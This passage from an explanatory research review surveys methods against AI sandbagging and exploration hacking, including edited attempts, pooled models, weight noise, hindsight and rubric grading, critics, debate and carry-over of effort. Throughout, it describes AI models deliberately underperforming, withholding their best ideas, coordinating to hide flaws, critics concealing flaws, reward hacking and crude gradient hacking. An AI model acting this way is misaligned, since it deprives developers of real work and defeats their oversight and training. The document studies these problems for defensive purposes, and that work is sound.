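A model that withholds its best ideas in nearly all its attempts gives RL almost nothing to reinforce, and demonstrations in the running example stop at 60. Researchers have proposed several ways to get better outputs to train on. People could correct parts of the model's attempts, several models could pool their attempts, a trusted model could try many times, or the developer could add random noise to the model's weights.

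### Correcting part of an attempt

People would struggle to write a long chain of reasoning for a model to imitate, but they may be able to improve one that the model has written. Redwood Research proposes that people make small changes to the model's attempt and train the model to imitate those changes.

Suppose a model is testing another model for deception. It has asked the other model the same questions with and without signs that it was being observed, the answers match, and it is about to conclude that the other model is honest. An editor replaces the conclusion with "but it may have recognised both versions as tests", and the model continues from there, so the editor has written one sentence of a project that may run to hundreds of pages.

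Training on an edit can reinforce text that the model would almost never produce. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the editor's next word. Imitating the edit raises the word's logit (the raw score that determines its probability) in proportion to 1 − *p*. Basic RL, with a reward of 1 for that word and 0 for any other, raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, because the model has to sample the word first. If *p* is one in a million, imitating the edit raises the logit a million times as much as RL does. Exploration hacking makes *p* tiny, so it stops RL from reinforcing the word, but imitating the edit still works.

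*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese but answering in English. The editor was a program, another model or both. It found the first place where an attempt broke the instruction, replaced as little text as possible and let the model continue, then repeated this until the attempt complied. The replacements averaged less than two tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Training targeted only these replacements, with a penalty that kept the rest of the model's writing close to the original.

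| Training of Qwen3-32B | Followed the instruction | Followed new kinds of instruction | Solved Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating the edited attempts in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating whole attempts obtained with a GPT model | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits to a fixed set of attempts | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits to new attempts as the model improved | 97% | 34% | 59% |

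Training the model to imitate whole attempts from other sources taught it to follow instructions but made it much worse at mathematics. Training it on edited versions of its own attempts also taught it to follow instructions, but lowered its mathematics score by two to four points. This is encouraging for a developer who suspects sandbagging, because a model's own way of working may be better than anything people can demonstrate, and edits leave most of it unchanged.

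The editor needs to know what good work looks like. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, correct its own failed attempts at 334 mathematics problems, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts. The model compared each attempt with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. When it continued from its original wrong step, it succeeded 0.07% of the time. When it continued from the corrected step, it succeeded 1.56% of the time, about 22 times as often. Corrections written without the reference solution raised the success rate to only 0.17%.

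An editor can use a reference solution to correct a model's attempt at a problem. Training on such corrections and then using RL raised accuracy on a set of Olympiad problems by nearly 14%. But a new research question has no reference solution, and without one an editor may do little better than the model did.

Neither study used human editors or models that were holding back, so Redwood Research's claim that people could use edits against sandbagging is still untested. Redwood also lists as an open question whether models' reasoning is too unlike human reasoning for people to edit. Editors would also need time to read far enough to find the errors. In the attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

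A more basic difficulty is that a model can sandbag on research without making an error. A list of ten competent ideas for detecting deception has no wrong step for an editor to correct. It falls short because it leaves out an eleventh idea, and an editor who could write that idea would not need the model. The editor could instead insert a prompt, such as "these are all standard, so what would catch a model that recognises tests?", but the model could still respond with another ordinary idea.

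### Scoring single steps

People could also score parts of an attempt without rewriting them. For example, Redwood Research suggests asking whether the model completed a particular subtask well. If a research paper has sound code and a careless interpretation, a single low score discourages both. Separate scores let training reinforce the code and discourage the interpretation.

Scoring steps requires less from people than editing does, but it also gives the model less to learn from. Yang and colleagues point out that penalising a bad step doesn't ensure that a better one replaces it, and that finding the better step can be hard. If the model never samples the better step, exploration hacking is a problem for step scores, just as it is for a single score.

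Finding out how much a step contributed also takes a lot of resources. One method is to continue from the same point many times and see how often the work succeeds. In mathematics, this takes computing power. For research ideas like those that Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested, each continuation could require another project of about 100 hours. People can instead judge a step by reading it, which is quick but brings back the problems of grading. Scoring the choice of method separately from the code does not help if the grader thinks a 60-point choice is as good as a 90-point one.

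Step scores are therefore most useful for the parts of a project that can be checked reliably. A developer can reward working code, complete records and correct statistics, which makes it harder for a model to hold back on this work unnoticed.

### Training several models on the best attempt

A developer can ask other models for better work instead of asking people. Several models attempt the same task, a grader picks the best attempt, and training makes that attempt more likely for all of them. If one model reveals something the others were withholding, this training teaches it to the others.

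Redwood Research argues that this would force sandbagging models to coordinate. They would all have to withhold the same things, and if one slipped, training would change what the others do, so they would have to agree again on what to withhold. A slip might start a chain reaction in which each improvement exposes more of what the models had been hiding.

How much pooling helps depends on what the models know. Suppose each sandbagging model sticks to one of ten approaches, picked at random because it can't tell which is best. One model has a 10% chance of picking the best approach. With five models, the chance that at least one picks it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with ten models it is 65%. But if every model knows about the same security flaw and wants to hide it, they can all leave it out of their outputs without communicating. Redwood Research therefore expects pooling to help much less when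 the models clearly know which outputs they want to avoid. Models with similar training might also tend to pick the same approach, so pooling near-copies could work little better than using one model.

There is evidence that models can learn from one another's successes. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with each model learning from both its own answers and its partner's. They compared this with training each model alone on twice as many of its own answers. One pair was two versions of Qwen3-4B.

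| Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 78.9% |
| Alone, with twice as many answers | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| Sharing answers without adjustment | 58.3% | 69.1% |
| Sharing answers with adjustments | 75.5% | 81.8% |

Even the stronger model gained from its partner. But sharing answers without the adjustments left both models worse than before training. The adjustments give more weight to answers from a stronger partner and less to answers that the learner would be unlikely to write.

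Reducing the weight of unlikely answers sounds like a problem for this use, because a withheld answer is by definition one that the model rarely writes. In practice the loss could be small. The method compares the two models' probabilities averaged over the length of the answer. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long, and the learner avoids it only by giving one crucial token a probability of one in a million, where its partner gives one in ten. If the models agree on the other tokens, the ratio is

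(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.99

so the answer keeps almost its full weight. An answer that the learner finds unfamiliar throughout would lose much more.

Pooling is also technically possible across different companies' models. Zhang and colleagues converted answers between the Qwen and Llama families, which divide text into tokens differently. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does the same and lets models exchange attempts, scores and verified successes while they train.

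Zhang and colleagues' models had no reason to withhold anything, so the results do not test whether sandbagging models would fail to coordinate. The experiments also relied on a reward function that could check every answer. Pooling supplies more attempts, but someone still has to choose among them. Suppose one of five models proposes an idea worth 90 and the others propose ideas worth 60. A grader that cannot distinguish between ideas worth 60 or more would pick the best one only one time in five, and less often if the other ideas were better written. Otherwise, all five models would train on an idea worth 60.

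The developer could instead try every idea. If five models each proposed eight, the 40 trials would cost about $108,000 for a single task, at the earlier study's $2,700 per trial.

### The best of many attempts by a trusted model

A trusted model avoids the risk that a whole pool withholds the same thing, but its work is usually worse. Redwood Research suggests narrowing the gap by having the trusted model attempt each task many times. A grader picks the best attempt, and the untrusted model is trained to imitate it.

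How much better the best attempt is depends on the number of attempts and on the grader. If quality follows a bell curve, then

average quality of the chosen attempt = μ + ρσ*E*

Here μ is the average quality of all attempts, σ is its standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and true quality. *E* is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *N* attempts usually lies. It is about 1.03 for four attempts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

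Suppose the trusted model's attempts average 45 points with a standard deviation of 6. The table shows the average quality of the attempt each of three graders chooses. The second grader's scores have a random error of 10 points, as in the running example. The third grader's scores have a correlation of 0.16 with true quality, the figure that Si, Hashimoto and Yang found for human ideas.

| Attempts per task | Perfect grader | Random error of 10 points | Correlation of 0.16 |
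|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 51 | 48 | 46 |
| 16 | 56 | 50 | 47 |
| 100 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

If a 45-point model makes 100 attempts at each task and a perfect grader picks the best, the resulting demonstrations score 60 points, compared with about 47 if the weakest grader picks. The sandbagging model in the example already delivers work worth 50 points, so training it to closely imitate the weakest grader's picks would make it worse.

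The attempts may be easy to generate, but reading 100 research proposals at 32 minutes each to get one demonstration takes about 53 hours. A developer might not need many demonstrations, though. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that sandbagged and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. One model improved by about 35 percentage points, but the password that turned off its sandbagging improved it by only 13, so the demonstration must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

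This is less encouraging for research than it looks. The demonstrations came from a version of Claude that was stronger than the sandbagging models, while a trusted model would usually be weaker. The team also used a grader both to find a correct demonstration and to pick the best-scoring version of the model as it kept training on that one demonstration. The sandbagging models were password-locked, so they may have been unusually easy to restore.

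The closest test with a weaker teacher is the programming experiment by Jang and colleagues, which kept the better half of the smaller model's solutions. This was a mild form of choosing the best of many attempts, and tests of the code made the choice reliable. Redwood Research goes further in its proposal. It hopes that if the trusted model's best attempts sometimes beat what the sandbagging model delivers, imitating them will also lead the sandbagging model to explore better work of its own. This claim rests on argument rather than an experiment, and Redwood Research itself objects that a capable model may recognise work far below its own level as someone else's and imitate it only in situations where it expects to see such work.

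Trusted models are more promising for pieces of a project. Redwood Research notes that a long task may contain subtasks that trusted models can do well, and that developers might also have examples of how to divide up such a task. For example, a trusted model could write 16 versions of the code that queries the tested model and counts its lies, and developers could use tests to pick the best one. Choosing the best of 16 research questions would still depend on the weak graders in the table.

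### Adding noise to the weights

The remaining proposal, which needs no teacher, is to make random changes to the model's weights. Deliberate underperformance may be more fragile than the ability it hides, because to sandbag, a model has to recognise the situation, decide to do badly and produce a convincing failure. If the changes disrupt any of these steps before they damage the ability itself, the model will do better.

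Tice and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on models that other researchers' instructions or training had made worse at multiple-choice questions. They replaced each weight *w* with *w* + ε, where ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and measured accuracy as σ increased. Taylor and colleagues describe the measure they used:

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

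Some sandbagging models improved under noise, while ordinary models tended to get worse. The improvement appeared only within a fairly narrow range of noise levels, so a developer would have to search for that range.

A ratio slightly above 1 means little, because the measure takes the best result from several noise levels. Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly and noise has no effect on it. Over ten noise levels, luck alone would raise the highest accuracy to about 58%, a ratio of 1.15.

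Later results were weaker. After their contest, Taylor and colleagues added noise to their two sandbagging models, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. On average, noise multiplied scores by 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and by 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant but small: a score of 40% would rise to about 44% in the first case and 42% in the second. Scores on some tasks improved by 25%, but noise often raised performance even when the password had already unlocked the model. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been told to sandbag. It may therefore work best against the shallowest kind of sandbagging, which RL can also remove.

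Redwood Research also reports negative initial results. In one early test, researchers added noise to the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes) of a password-locked mathematics model. They found no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token, and only a small one when it sampled more randomly, even with the best of 100 noise patterns. They then used noisy copies of the model to generate attempts for RL, but this did not improve the results of training. Jang and colleagues got their more favourable result by adding noise only to the weights that held the lock.

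Noise is also likely to work better for short answers than for research. If it adds a 2% chance of spoiling each step of a project, the chance of getting through 100 steps without such a mistake is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Taylor and colleagues add that trying many noise levels and patterns takes a lot of compute on long tasks.

Redwood Research thinks noise could be extremely valuable if it made models reveal secrets they have in mind as they write. For example, if one noisy answer in 10,000 contained the secret passphrase, a developer could check them all automatically and train on the one that worked. A research idea withheld from a list might also appear in one of 10,000 noisy answers, most of them worse than usual. But reviewing them all at 32 minutes each would take about 5,300 hours, and a reviewer might still score the withheld idea no higher than an ordinary one.

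## Ways to grade open-ended work more reliably

A reviewer who would score a withheld idea no higher than an ordinary one might do better if given a known answer to compare the idea with, a list of what good work on the question has to include, or another model that points out flaws.

### Research questions from the past

People can grade old research better than new research because they know how it turned out. A grader in 1880 would have marked down a proposal that assumed there was no aether, but a grader today would not. A developer can therefore give a model an old research question and the papers available at the time, then compare the model's proposal with what researchers later found.

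He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to read summaries of two earlier papers and state the main insight of a later paper that combined their ideas. They collected about 17,000 later papers. For each one, a language model identified the two earlier papers and wrote a short statement of the main insight. A judge model rated the similarity between this statement and Qwen3-4B's from 1 to 10, and GRPO used the ratings as rewards.

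The training papers were about language processing and dated from before July 2023, while the test papers were newer and covered many fields. Qwen3-4B scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, before training and 34% higher than it afterward. Gemini 3 Pro was also the main test judge. It had not supplied the training rewards, but it had reworded the target insights. On 60 insights, its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings of two PhD students. Experts barely agree on which research ideas are best, so comparing two statements seems much easier than judging ideas.

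Similarity to a single paper is a narrow target, since the same two earlier papers could lead to many good ideas. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, widened it by comparing each proposal with a whole year of later papers from leading conferences:

score = highest similarity between the proposal and any of the ten later papers closest to it

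Models were fine-tuned on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers and tested on 2025 papers. The score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of its proposals with proposals reconstructed from published papers, and preferred each kind 25 times. A coding agent also carried out two of the model's proposals, and one of them improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 4%. Both had high scores, so these results are weak evidence about the model's other proposals.

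This kind of score favours whatever researchers went on to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards mainstream and incremental work and can unfairly mark down an original idea that nobody pursued. Suppose a model proposes a 90-point test for deception that resembles no later paper and gets a similarity score of 4, while a 60-point test that several groups published gets an 8. RL would train the model to propose the 60-point test. Hindsight therefore raises the ceiling from what a reviewer could have recognised at the time to what the field had found when the developer collected the papers, but a sandbagging model could still withhold anything better.

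Counting citations gives more weight to the papers that mattered. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model trained on pairs of papers from the same field and year, where the preferred paper has significantly more citations. The judge's predictions then serve as rewards for a model that writes research ideas. But citations also measure popularity, and unpublished ideas have no citations.

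Models can still improve a lot on these measures. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that researchers published in 2026. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the work those papers cited, and 18% at matching the papers' ideas. A developer can't tell from such a score whether a model lacks judgement, is holding back or has proposed good work that nobody has done yet.

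### Predicting the results of experiments

Comparing a model's prediction with a measured result avoids part of this problem, because a method's performance on a benchmark doesn't depend on how fashionable the idea was. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

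They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs from after its training data ended, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 51.9% without the fine-tuning, which is close to guessing. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the fine-tuned system got 64.4% right, while a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. That is a difference of only seven pairs, but the system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas that researchers had already tested.

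The system was less easily misled than the experts by ideas that used complicated mathematics but did not work. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also barely changed the system's accuracy. Training on real outcomes can therefore reduce bias, because a grader that favors impressive writing will often predict the wrong winner.

A predictor of this kind could replace some of the trials that make research expensive to grade. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a frozen language model that reads records of past experiments. Each record contains a task, a proposal and the measured gain. The frozen model predicts the gain from each new proposal, and RL uses that prediction to reward the model that wrote the proposal.

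*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately current models make such predictions. Three models proposed and made 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results (*R*² = 0.49).

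With a correlation of 0.7, a grader would be far more useful than the weak graders in the earlier example of choosing among a trusted model's attempts. If 100 attempts average 45 points with a standard deviation of 6, the chosen attempt would be worth

45 + 0.7 × 6 × 2.51 ≈ 56

on average, compared with 60 for a perfect grader and 47 for the weakest one.

All five models also underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This harms training less than ranking the ideas in the wrong order does, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor therefore leaves the advantages the same.

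The correlation of 0.7 is probably too optimistic for research ideas. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, and telling good changes from bad ones may be easier than ranking ten sincere proposals. Accuracy also varied a great deal between competitions, with GPT-6 Astra's *R*² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. The competitions had exact scores, whereas a new test for deception may have no agreed measure of success.

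Grading against known outcomes doesn't rule out reward hacking either. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that early attempts to train a predictor with RL alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of complete reasoning before applying RL.

If a model that predicts experimental results is sandbagging, training it on known outcomes can penalise its deliberate mistakes. But when a developer uses it to choose which new ideas to try, it can predict a poor result for a good idea, and if nobody runs the experiment, nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong. The developer could try a random sample of the rejected ideas, but a 5% sample would miss any particular idea 95% of the time.

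### Answers that leak

Questions from the past are useful only if the answers aren't in the model's original training data. If they are, further training may reward the model for recalling the later paper instead of working out a good idea. He-Yueya and colleagues tested on papers from after July 2023, but Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and its original training data may include many of them. The model's score before further training suggests that it wasn't simply recalling them, though the further training could have made recall easier.

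Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several other leaks:

- Models sometimes know about events after the date on which their training data supposedly ended. Later training and standing instructions can add newer information.
- Search tools return newer material even when researchers restrict the dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
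- The choice of question can give away the answer. If someone in 2025 asks whether an event will happen before 2040 and already has the answer, the event must have happened, because otherwise they would still be waiting.

The last problem has an equivalent in research. Papers mostly report approaches that worked, so a model that knows its question came from a paper can infer that the question has a workable answer. When a question is still open, the right conclusion may be that no available method works. Training on past questions could therefore make a model too quick to propose a method, and would give it little practice at recognising dead ends.

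Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work well. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell when they learned something. The method proposed there breaks the reasons for a prediction into separate claims, checks the date of each one and lets the model use only those that pass. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead aims to measure the damage:

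leakage = error the model would make with legitimate information − error it makes on the test

A developer could use such an estimate to correct a test score, but could not use the correction during RL to identify which of the model's answers came from memory.

The safest source of questions is research whose results are not yet public, like the two conference submissions that Kirgis and colleagues used. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model can't have learned anything after its release unless the developer changed its weights or instructions. But for a recent model, that leaves only a few months of new papers, and a new training run on later data would make those papers unusable as tests. A capable model may also recognise these questions and deliberately underperform only on questions that nobody has answered.

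### Criteria taken from published papers

A published paper can also supply the criteria for grading a new plan. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. One language model read each paper and wrote a research goal, a reference solution and a list of features a good plan must have. A second model kept the ten best items on the list. The model in training saw only the goal and had to write a plan of up to 750 words.

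A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the list in front of it. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and overlooking no flaws. The reward was

(items satisfied / total items) − penalty for breaking the format

The grader didn't need to be better at research than the model it graded, because the list gave it information that the other copy lacked. Ten specific questions also leave less room for random error than a single overall judgement. If the errors on the questions were independent, averaging the ten scores would cut the standard deviation of the error to about a third of that for a single question.

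Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 new goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met the requirements better, but preferred the untrained model's plans for clarity and feasibility.

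These results show that the training produced plans experts like, but nobody carried the plans out. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts also liked AI ideas until they saw the results. A plan for a fixed goal may be easier to judge than an idea for a new project, but the experts' preference is still weak evidence that the research would succeed.

Rewards were more effective than demonstrations in this experiment. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the reference solutions reduced the share of items that its plans satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%. RL raised it to 29.7%, higher than the reference solutions' 24.1%. Those solutions were vague summaries and so were easy to surpass, but the result shows that a model can do better than the available demonstrations when it has usable criteria. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may mostly have drawn out planning abilities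 that the models already had, which is what a developer would want from a method against sandbagging.

The grading was noisy for individual plans. Three stronger models graded with the same guidelines as the experts, and the two groups agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, they actually agreed about 65% of the time.

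The grading also remained biased. After about 120 training steps, the grades the model received from the weaker grader kept rising, but grades from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger grader, began to diverge from them. The model's plans had started to include superfluous details that may have misled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. A developer training the most capable model available would need human experts to detect this problem, because there would be no stronger model to use as a grader.

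### The ceiling that the criteria set

Experts rated 84% of the list items as at least necessary for a good plan. But criteria taken from a paper can also describe the authors' own approach. In one of the study's examples, the goal was to improve the instructions language models are given for using software tools. One item required trial and error that simulates how humans learn to use tools. A plan that found mistakes in the instructions by analysing the tools' code might be better, but it would fail that item.

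Suppose seven ordinary plans each satisfy eight of the ten items, and another plan is much better but satisfies only seven because it takes a different approach. GRPO gives the better plan an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the model away from its best work. Even if the better plan satisfied the same eight items as the others, it would get no extra reward, because no item rewards a plan for being better than the paper.

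The general guidelines are more open-ended. An item on whether a plan overlooks any flaws could in principle favour a plan worth 90 over one worth 60 if the grader can find the flaws in the second, but then the grader's ability again limits the grading. Removing the general guidelines hurt the smaller model's results about as much as removing the specific criteria did, so both were useful.

Written criteria make it harder for a sandbagging model to leave out things people know to ask for, such as a control group or a check for other explanations, but the model could meet every criterion and still leave out its best idea. If a developer has criteria that reliably identify work that deserves a score of 60, they can probably use them to train a model to that level without writing any demonstrations.

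### Critics that know more than the judge

A judge could use another model to find flaws that the criteria missed, because judges can often confirm a flaw they would never have found themselves. For example, a proposed test for deception may compare two sets of questions that look well matched. If the model finds that one set includes a file name that appears only in tests, the judge can check this in a minute and lower the score.

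Critics could reduce bias and also raise the ceiling on what a judge can assess. A critic might explain why an unusual proposal is better than it looks, or name an approach missing from a list of ideas. The judge's score would then depend on what they can understand after an explanation, which may be much more than they could work out alone. The model reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues already found many real faults.

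But a capable critic may have the same reasons to hold back as the model it reviews, and may even be a copy of that model. Redwood Research treats critics holding back as an important case of exploration hacking. If a critic never mentions the file name, the judge gives the flawed test a high score and training has no good criticism to reinforce.

Redwood Research proposes training critics aggressively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. A person could take a sound proposal, remove its control group or add an error to its statistics, and reward the critic for finding the change. The developer can check the criticism because they know what the critic should have said. In a debate between two models, people can insert flaws into the debaters' arguments as well as the original work, and can also contribute their own arguments.

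The remedy doesn't directly work for flaws that no person would have found. A critic that is confident people don't know about a flaw can leave it out without risking its reward. Criticisms of these flaws may be the most valuable, since people might easily understand them once a critic had made them.

To withhold only the flaws that people don't know about, the critic would have to guess correctly which ones those are. Suppose it withholds a flaw only when it is 99% sure that no person knows about it, and its confidence is accurate. Out of every 1,000 flaws it withholds in training, people would know of about ten, and each of those would give training a chance to correct the critic. Redwood Research hopes that these corrections could carry over to criticisms people could not make themselves. But errors that people insert may look different from errors that arise naturally, and a critic that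 could tell them apart would withhold fewer of the flaws people know about.

Developers could make the guess harder by using flaws that took people a long time to find, such as the weak baselines and poor metrics that reviewers in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang noticed only after the trials. A critic that saw only the original proposal couldn't assume that people had missed these flaws. This would combine criticism with hindsight, but the later reviews would have to stay out of the critic's training data.

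### What debate assumes about exploration

In debate, two models argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and RL rewards the winner. Researchers hope that honesty is the best strategy for both models, because a dishonest claim gives the opponent something to attack.

Debaters can also break a large question into smaller ones. If each claim rests on five others and the argument is four levels deep, a full examination would reach 625 (5⁴) claims at the bottom level. Instead, the debaters follow a single path down to one disputed claim, and the judge rules only on that. If the debaters are good, one path can show who would have won the full examination, much as a single game of Go shows which player is stronger.

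In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, mainly from the UK's AISI, set out what would have to be true for debate to work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that debate training could limit the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, but only if the agent doesn't deliberately underperform during training.

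The argument for debate requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently. This assumes away much of the problem for a developer worried about sandbagging. If both debaters avoid the same strong argument, their rewards level off early and training only appears to have reached equilibrium. Competition doesn't solve this by itself, because training can't reward a winning argument that neither debater tries.

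Buhl and colleagues therefore call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best as a lower bound on what the untrusted model should be able to find. In the running example, this bound would be at most 60. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking by that debater, although the same result could occur if the opponent was also holding back.

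They expected a solution to need new methods that examine a model's internal workings. They did not know how to obtain robust guarantees and described this as a major gap. They also suggested deliberately building models that hack exploration to test countermeasures, and Jang and colleagues did this the following year. Even a guarantee that a model explores fully would be of limited use if the grader is poor, because the model will still learn whatever the grader rewards.

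### Whether debate would work for research ideas

Experiments have found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Buhl and colleagues report that this result has not carried over to settings where the debaters know little or nothing more than the judge. That is discouraging for using debate to grade research ideas, because an expert judge can usually read the same papers as the model, and the model's advantage would come from reasoning better about them.

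A debater may also be right without being able to show it step by step. Buhl and colleagues single out AI research as a field where good taste and good plans may be hard to defend by deduction. An experienced researcher may favour one experiment over another because of hundreds of past projects, but be unable to break that preference down into claims a judge could check. A 90-point idea based on such judgement could lose to a 60-point idea that is easier to argue for.

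A dishonest debater could avoid losing by making an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a newer form of debate would prevent this. In it, one model breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns each claim a probability. This method works only for questions where small errors in those probabilities don't change the final answer.

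Judges also make errors. Buhl and colleagues expect the random ones to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as shared cognitive biases. Researchers could measure systematic errors on questions with known answers, but judges who are accurate on mathematics may still be biased about research. In practice, a model would also have to stand in for the human judges during most of the training, and it might deliberately misrepresent their views.

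Debate is also better suited to catching false claims than omissions. Everything in a list of ten competent ideas may be true even if the model left out a better one. Buhl and colleagues propose debating questions such as whether a research paper is informative or whether an action was the right next step. A debater could answer these by naming a better option, but a model that withheld an idea from its list could withhold it from the debate too.

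A developer could use the three methods together, because each leaves a different part of the grading problem unsolved.

| Method | Random error | Ceiling | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions with known answers | Lower, because comparing work with an answer is easier than judging its quality | Rises to the best answer that people have found | Less reward for polish, but favours approaches that researchers pursued and published |
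| Written criteria from papers | Lower, because the score averages several specific items | Close to the level of the source paper, except where open-ended items let a strong grader see further | Favours the paper's own approach and, after long training, unnecessary detail |
| Critics and debate | Averages out over training | Could rise to whatever a judge can understand, if the critics reveal what they know | Critics can expose false or empty claims, but judges' shared biases remain |

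## Whether effort restored on gradable tasks carries over to the rest

Even the best of these grading methods will leave some research ideas that nobody can score reliably. A developer might not need to score them if training on other tasks changes how the model approaches all of its work. People can demonstrate or check most programming, much of mathematics and the routine steps of experiments. Developers hope that training a model to full effort on these tasks will also improve its work on tasks left out of training, an effect called carry-over. In the running example, training the model on code with thorough tests would raise its research ideas from 50 towards 90 without anyone grading them.

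### A general decision and a local one

Redwood Research suggests thinking of a sandbagging model's output as the result of two decisions. The general decision is whether to sandbag at all, and the local one is whether to sandbag on this type of task. Training on good code could change the general decision, which would improve the model's research ideas too, or it could change only the local one, in which case the model would write better code but keep withholding its best ideas.

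The training loss covers only the training tasks, so it doesn't determine whether a model also stops sandbagging on other work. If the training tasks are all coding tasks, a model that has stopped sandbagging everywhere and one that has stopped only on code can write equally good code and so have the same loss. The weight updates could produce either model.

One reason to expect restored effort to carry over is that a model has no memory from one task to the next, apart from what training has stored in its weights. To sandbag everywhere except on the training tasks, it therefore has to predict from each input whether developers have good examples of that kind of work. It must do this correctly and consistently, without writing its reasoning where people could read it.

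However, a model could recognise the training examples as someone else's work, or it could deliberately avoid sandbagging on tasks for which developers are likely to have examples. Training would then teach it which tasks to treat as exceptions without changing its general decision to sandbag. Redwood Research calls this a crude form of gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it.

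Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well on tasks with easily verifiable answers and continue to sandbag elsewhere. To do so, the model would have to predict which kind of task it has been given, which may not be very hard for research ideas.

### A chain reaction of corrections

Even a small drop in a model's general inclination to sandbag could grow. Redwood Research describes a chain reaction that starts when training rewards something the model meant to withhold. If this makes the model slightly less inclined to sandbag, it reveals other good work, training rewards that too, and the inclination weakens further. To stop the reaction, the model would have to accept being trained to reveal some things while still withholding others after every update. Redwood Research thinks this might be so difficult that the model would end up revealing even work that no human could have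 produced.

Whether the reaction keeps going depends on how much each correction exposes. Let *R* be the average number of further pieces of withheld work that the model reveals after each correction and that training then rewards. One initial correction leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

corrections if *R* is below 1. The total is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the reaction can continue until the model has little left to withhold.

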